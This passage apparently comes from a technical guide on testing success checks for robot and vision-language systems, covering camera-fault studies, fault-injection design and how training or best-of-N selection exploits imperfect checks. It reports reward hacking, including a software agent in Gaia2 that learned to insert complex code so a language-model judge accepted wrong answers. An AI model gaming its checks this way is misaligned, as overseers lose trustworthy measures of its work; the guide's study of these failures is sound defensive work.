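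The builder should freeze the picture both before and after the point where the software adds the timestamp, because some software may put the current time on an old image, which defeats a test of the image's age. The outside clock suggested earlier can reveal a freeze that the timestamps don't show.

Finally, the builder should run the same tasks without any faults, because a checking system that never gives a verdict would do well on most rows of the table but be useless.

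### "Blackout vs. Freeze"

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how camera faults affect two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T. Their simulated robot had one camera overlooking the scene and one on its wrist. They replaced the images from one camera with black frames or a repeated old frame, starting either at the beginning of an attempt or after the gripper had closed. They trained versions of both models with and without joint and gripper data.

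The table gives success rates for the versions with these data when the fault began at the start. Each figure comes from 450 attempts.

| Camera fault | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% |

Camera faults with similar success rates posed different dangers. In 150 attempts per condition, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% with a black wrist-camera image and in none with a frozen one. It pushed other objects aside in 5.3% of attempts with the black image and 42.7% with the frozen one. Contact forces stayed above 100 N for at least five control steps in 0% of attempts with the black image and 36.0% with the frozen one. For GR00T, a joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3% of attempts with the black image and 82.0% with the frozen one.

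When the wrist image fault began after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object more often with a black image (4.0% of attempts) than with a frozen one (2.0%). Without joint and gripper data, the rates were 28.7% and 6.7%.

A frozen image is also harder to notice at first. During the first second, the movement commands pointed in almost the same direction as in normal operation. With a frozen wrist camera, they had almost no relation to the normal direction by about 2.5 to 4 seconds. A check for strange movement alone would therefore react late, but a check of the image's age could react within a fraction of a second.

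In ten trials per condition on a real arm, π0.5 succeeded ten times with normal images, nine with a black scene camera and five with a frozen one. It never succeeded when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the robot touched something it should not have, so a report of "task complete" would have been true but would have omitted the contact.

Suh and colleagues' results show that a builder should test both kinds of fault and record contacts, forces and drops as well as success. Suh and colleagues tested control programs rather than language reports, and trained each version only once, so their results can't show how often a VLM would describe a frozen scene as current.

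Repairs need the same tests. When the researchers replaced the black scene image inside π0.5 with an average of normal training images, the success rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the robot also disturbed other objects in 13.3% of attempts, up from 6.7%.

### Confirming that the fault arrived

A fault-injection test is useless if the fault never reaches the system. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, set a simulated robot's sensor delay to about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. The simulator had stored only half a second of history when the planner requested the scene, so the actual delay was 0.5 seconds each time and the block's position was always wrong by 2.5 cm. Joy noticed and reported this. Without the log of actual delays, the three identical tests would have looked like evidence that the robot could tolerate increasing delays.

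Another fault corrupted the text of the robot's plan. The language model failed every attempt, while a scripted planner succeeded every time. But the scripted planner never wrote its plan as text, so the fault couldn't affect it, and its perfect score is not evidence of robustness. Joy's study covers one simulated task with five attempts for each planner at each setting, so it is more useful as a warning about test design than as a measurement of how robots fail.

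For the kitchen robot, the log should record when each fault starts and ends, the reading before and after it, and the age of every image the checks used.

### Are cheaper checks less trustworthy?

In their survey "No Free Checker", Wan and colleagues compare checks by availability and credibility. Availability covers how few resources a verdict takes, how early it arrives and how often the robot can request one. Credibility is how much we can infer about the task from a high score. They divide checks into human judgements, written rules, learned models and signals from within the robot's control model, and conclude that credibility falls as availability rises.

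Park and colleagues' detector seems to contradict this. It uses the control model's internal signals, which are the most available source and supposedly the least credible. It takes about 0.001 seconds per step and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.843, while a VLM watching the same simulated attempts took 2.343 seconds and reached 0.712.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. The detector had been trained on attempts labelled as successes or failures, while the VLM had not. The researchers also counted an attempt as failed if the VLM judged even one frame a failure, which gave it many chances to raise a false alarm. In another simulator, the detector's balanced accuracy fell from 0.856 on familiar tasks to 0.713 on new ones.

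Even so, the result rules out a strict version of the trade-off, in which a faster check is always less credible. A gripper reading is another exception, because it is fast, needs few resources and is good evidence for the narrow claim that no mug is between the fingers. Wan and colleagues allow for such cases, writing that rules need few resources and can be very reliable once the necessary measurements exist. The trade-off is more convincing for checks meant to judge any task, because the labels or measurements that would make them credible are expensive to collect.

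The survey's list of metrics is more useful to a builder than its ranking. It asks researchers to report nine:

| Metric | Question for the kitchen robot's check |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts | How many separate attempts are behind each rate? |
| Errors by type | How many false acceptances and false rejections were there, and out of how many labels? |
| Type of attempt | Did a person control the arm, or did the robot's own program? |
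| Agreement with people | How often does the check match human labels, and how often do two people agree? |
| Calibration | Are 80% of claims with a score of 0.8 true? |
| Transfer between robots | How much does the error rate rise on a different arm? |
| Confirmed gain | If training raises the check's score, how much of the gain do other checks confirm? |
| Error over training | How does the check's error rate change as the robot learns? |
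| Errors under search | Which false claims does a deliberate search get past the check? |

The last three apply when something is searching for results that the check will accept.

### When the check becomes a training reward

A builder may want to use a good check to train the robot by rewarding each attempt that passes. Training then reinforces whatever behaviour the check accepts, including behaviour it accepts by mistake.

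Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on the drawer task. Before training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's exact record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

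On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, and to 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. A builder who looked only at success would still have concluded that Robometer was working well.

The cause is that training compares an outcome with all the others it could replace, not just with success. With a common penalty for changing the control program too much, training ideally multiplies the frequency of each outcome by e^(score/*β*) and then rescales the results to 100%. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. In this invented example, *β* is 0.4:

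| Outcome | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right mug on the tray | 0.80 | 20% | 42% |
| Wrong mug on the tray | 0.75 | 15% | 28% |
| Any other failure | 0.20 | 65% | 30% |

The wrong mug becomes almost twice as common, even though the right mug has a higher score. Suppose the check accepts every attempt with the wrong mug and rejects all other failures. Its false acceptance rate rises from 15/80 (19%) to 28/58 (48%). The rate measured in the old test no longer applies because the mix of failures has changed, even though the check has not.

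This calculation can also identify likely problems before training begins. If a known kind of failure scores well above the outcomes it could replace, training will probably make it more common. Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would cause trouble. In that arrangement, training raised the share of wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69%. They also found a fix for the drawer task, which was to score each attempt on new images in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Such images are easy to produce in a simulator but much harder to produce from real camera images.

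Choosing among several possible actions can cause the same problem without any training. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a simulated robot generated many candidate actions and carried out the one that scored best on an imperfect check. In one group of tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 lowered the share of attempts completed safely from 82% to 70%. The researchers picked this group because the effect was strong there, so the drop is not typical. With a perfect check, the same increase raised safe completion across all cases from 43.8% to 49.8%.

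Software agents have also exploited their checks. In training experiments for *Gaia2*, an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its answers, which led the language model judging them to accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such cases in language models, concludes that a systematic false acceptance is more dangerous if the system being trained can produce the answers that trigger it. An error that is rare when a check is first tested can therefore become common as the system learns to trigger it.

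To detect this, Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the robot before and after training with both the training check and other checks not used in training. If the training check's score rises by 0.30 and the average score from the other checks rises by 0.06, the other checks support only a fifth of the gain. But if those checks are VLMs that make the same mistake as the training check, they will also support a false gain, so a person should label a sample of attempts from after training. Any threshold from conformal prediction also needs new examples.

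### After an update

Earlier test results may also no longer hold after the VLM is replaced, even if the new one is better and the check stays the same. Suppose the old VLM makes 100 false claims per 1,000. Of these, 80 are about objects that are clearly absent, and the check accepts 5% of them. In the other 20, the VLM mistakes an object for a similar-looking one, such as a jar for a mug, and the check accepts 40%. In total, the check accepts 12 of the 100 false claims.

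The new VLM makes only 30 false claims, 10 about clearly absent objects and 20 about similar-looking ones. The check accepts 8.5 of these on average, so its false acceptance rate rises to 28%, even though fewer false claims pass in total. A builder who kept using the old 12% would expect the check to accept 3 or 4 false claims per 1,000, when it actually accepts 8 or 9.

Stored reports can't be used to test how well the check works with a new VLM, because the old VLM wrote them. The new VLM has to write its own reports, first on the stored images, which already have labels for many of the facts, and then on a fresh sample from ordinary work. If only the detector or its threshold changes, the old reports can be reused unless they were used to choose the new threshold. A new prompt can change the VLM's mistakes as much as a new model can, so it needs the same test.

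A company that hosts a VLM may also change it without the builder doing anything, so the log should record the model's version with every report, and the robot should be tested on the same staged scenes every week. A sudden change in its answers is a reason to start labelling again, but unchanged answers on 50 scenes can't rule out a new error that occurs once in 200 reports.
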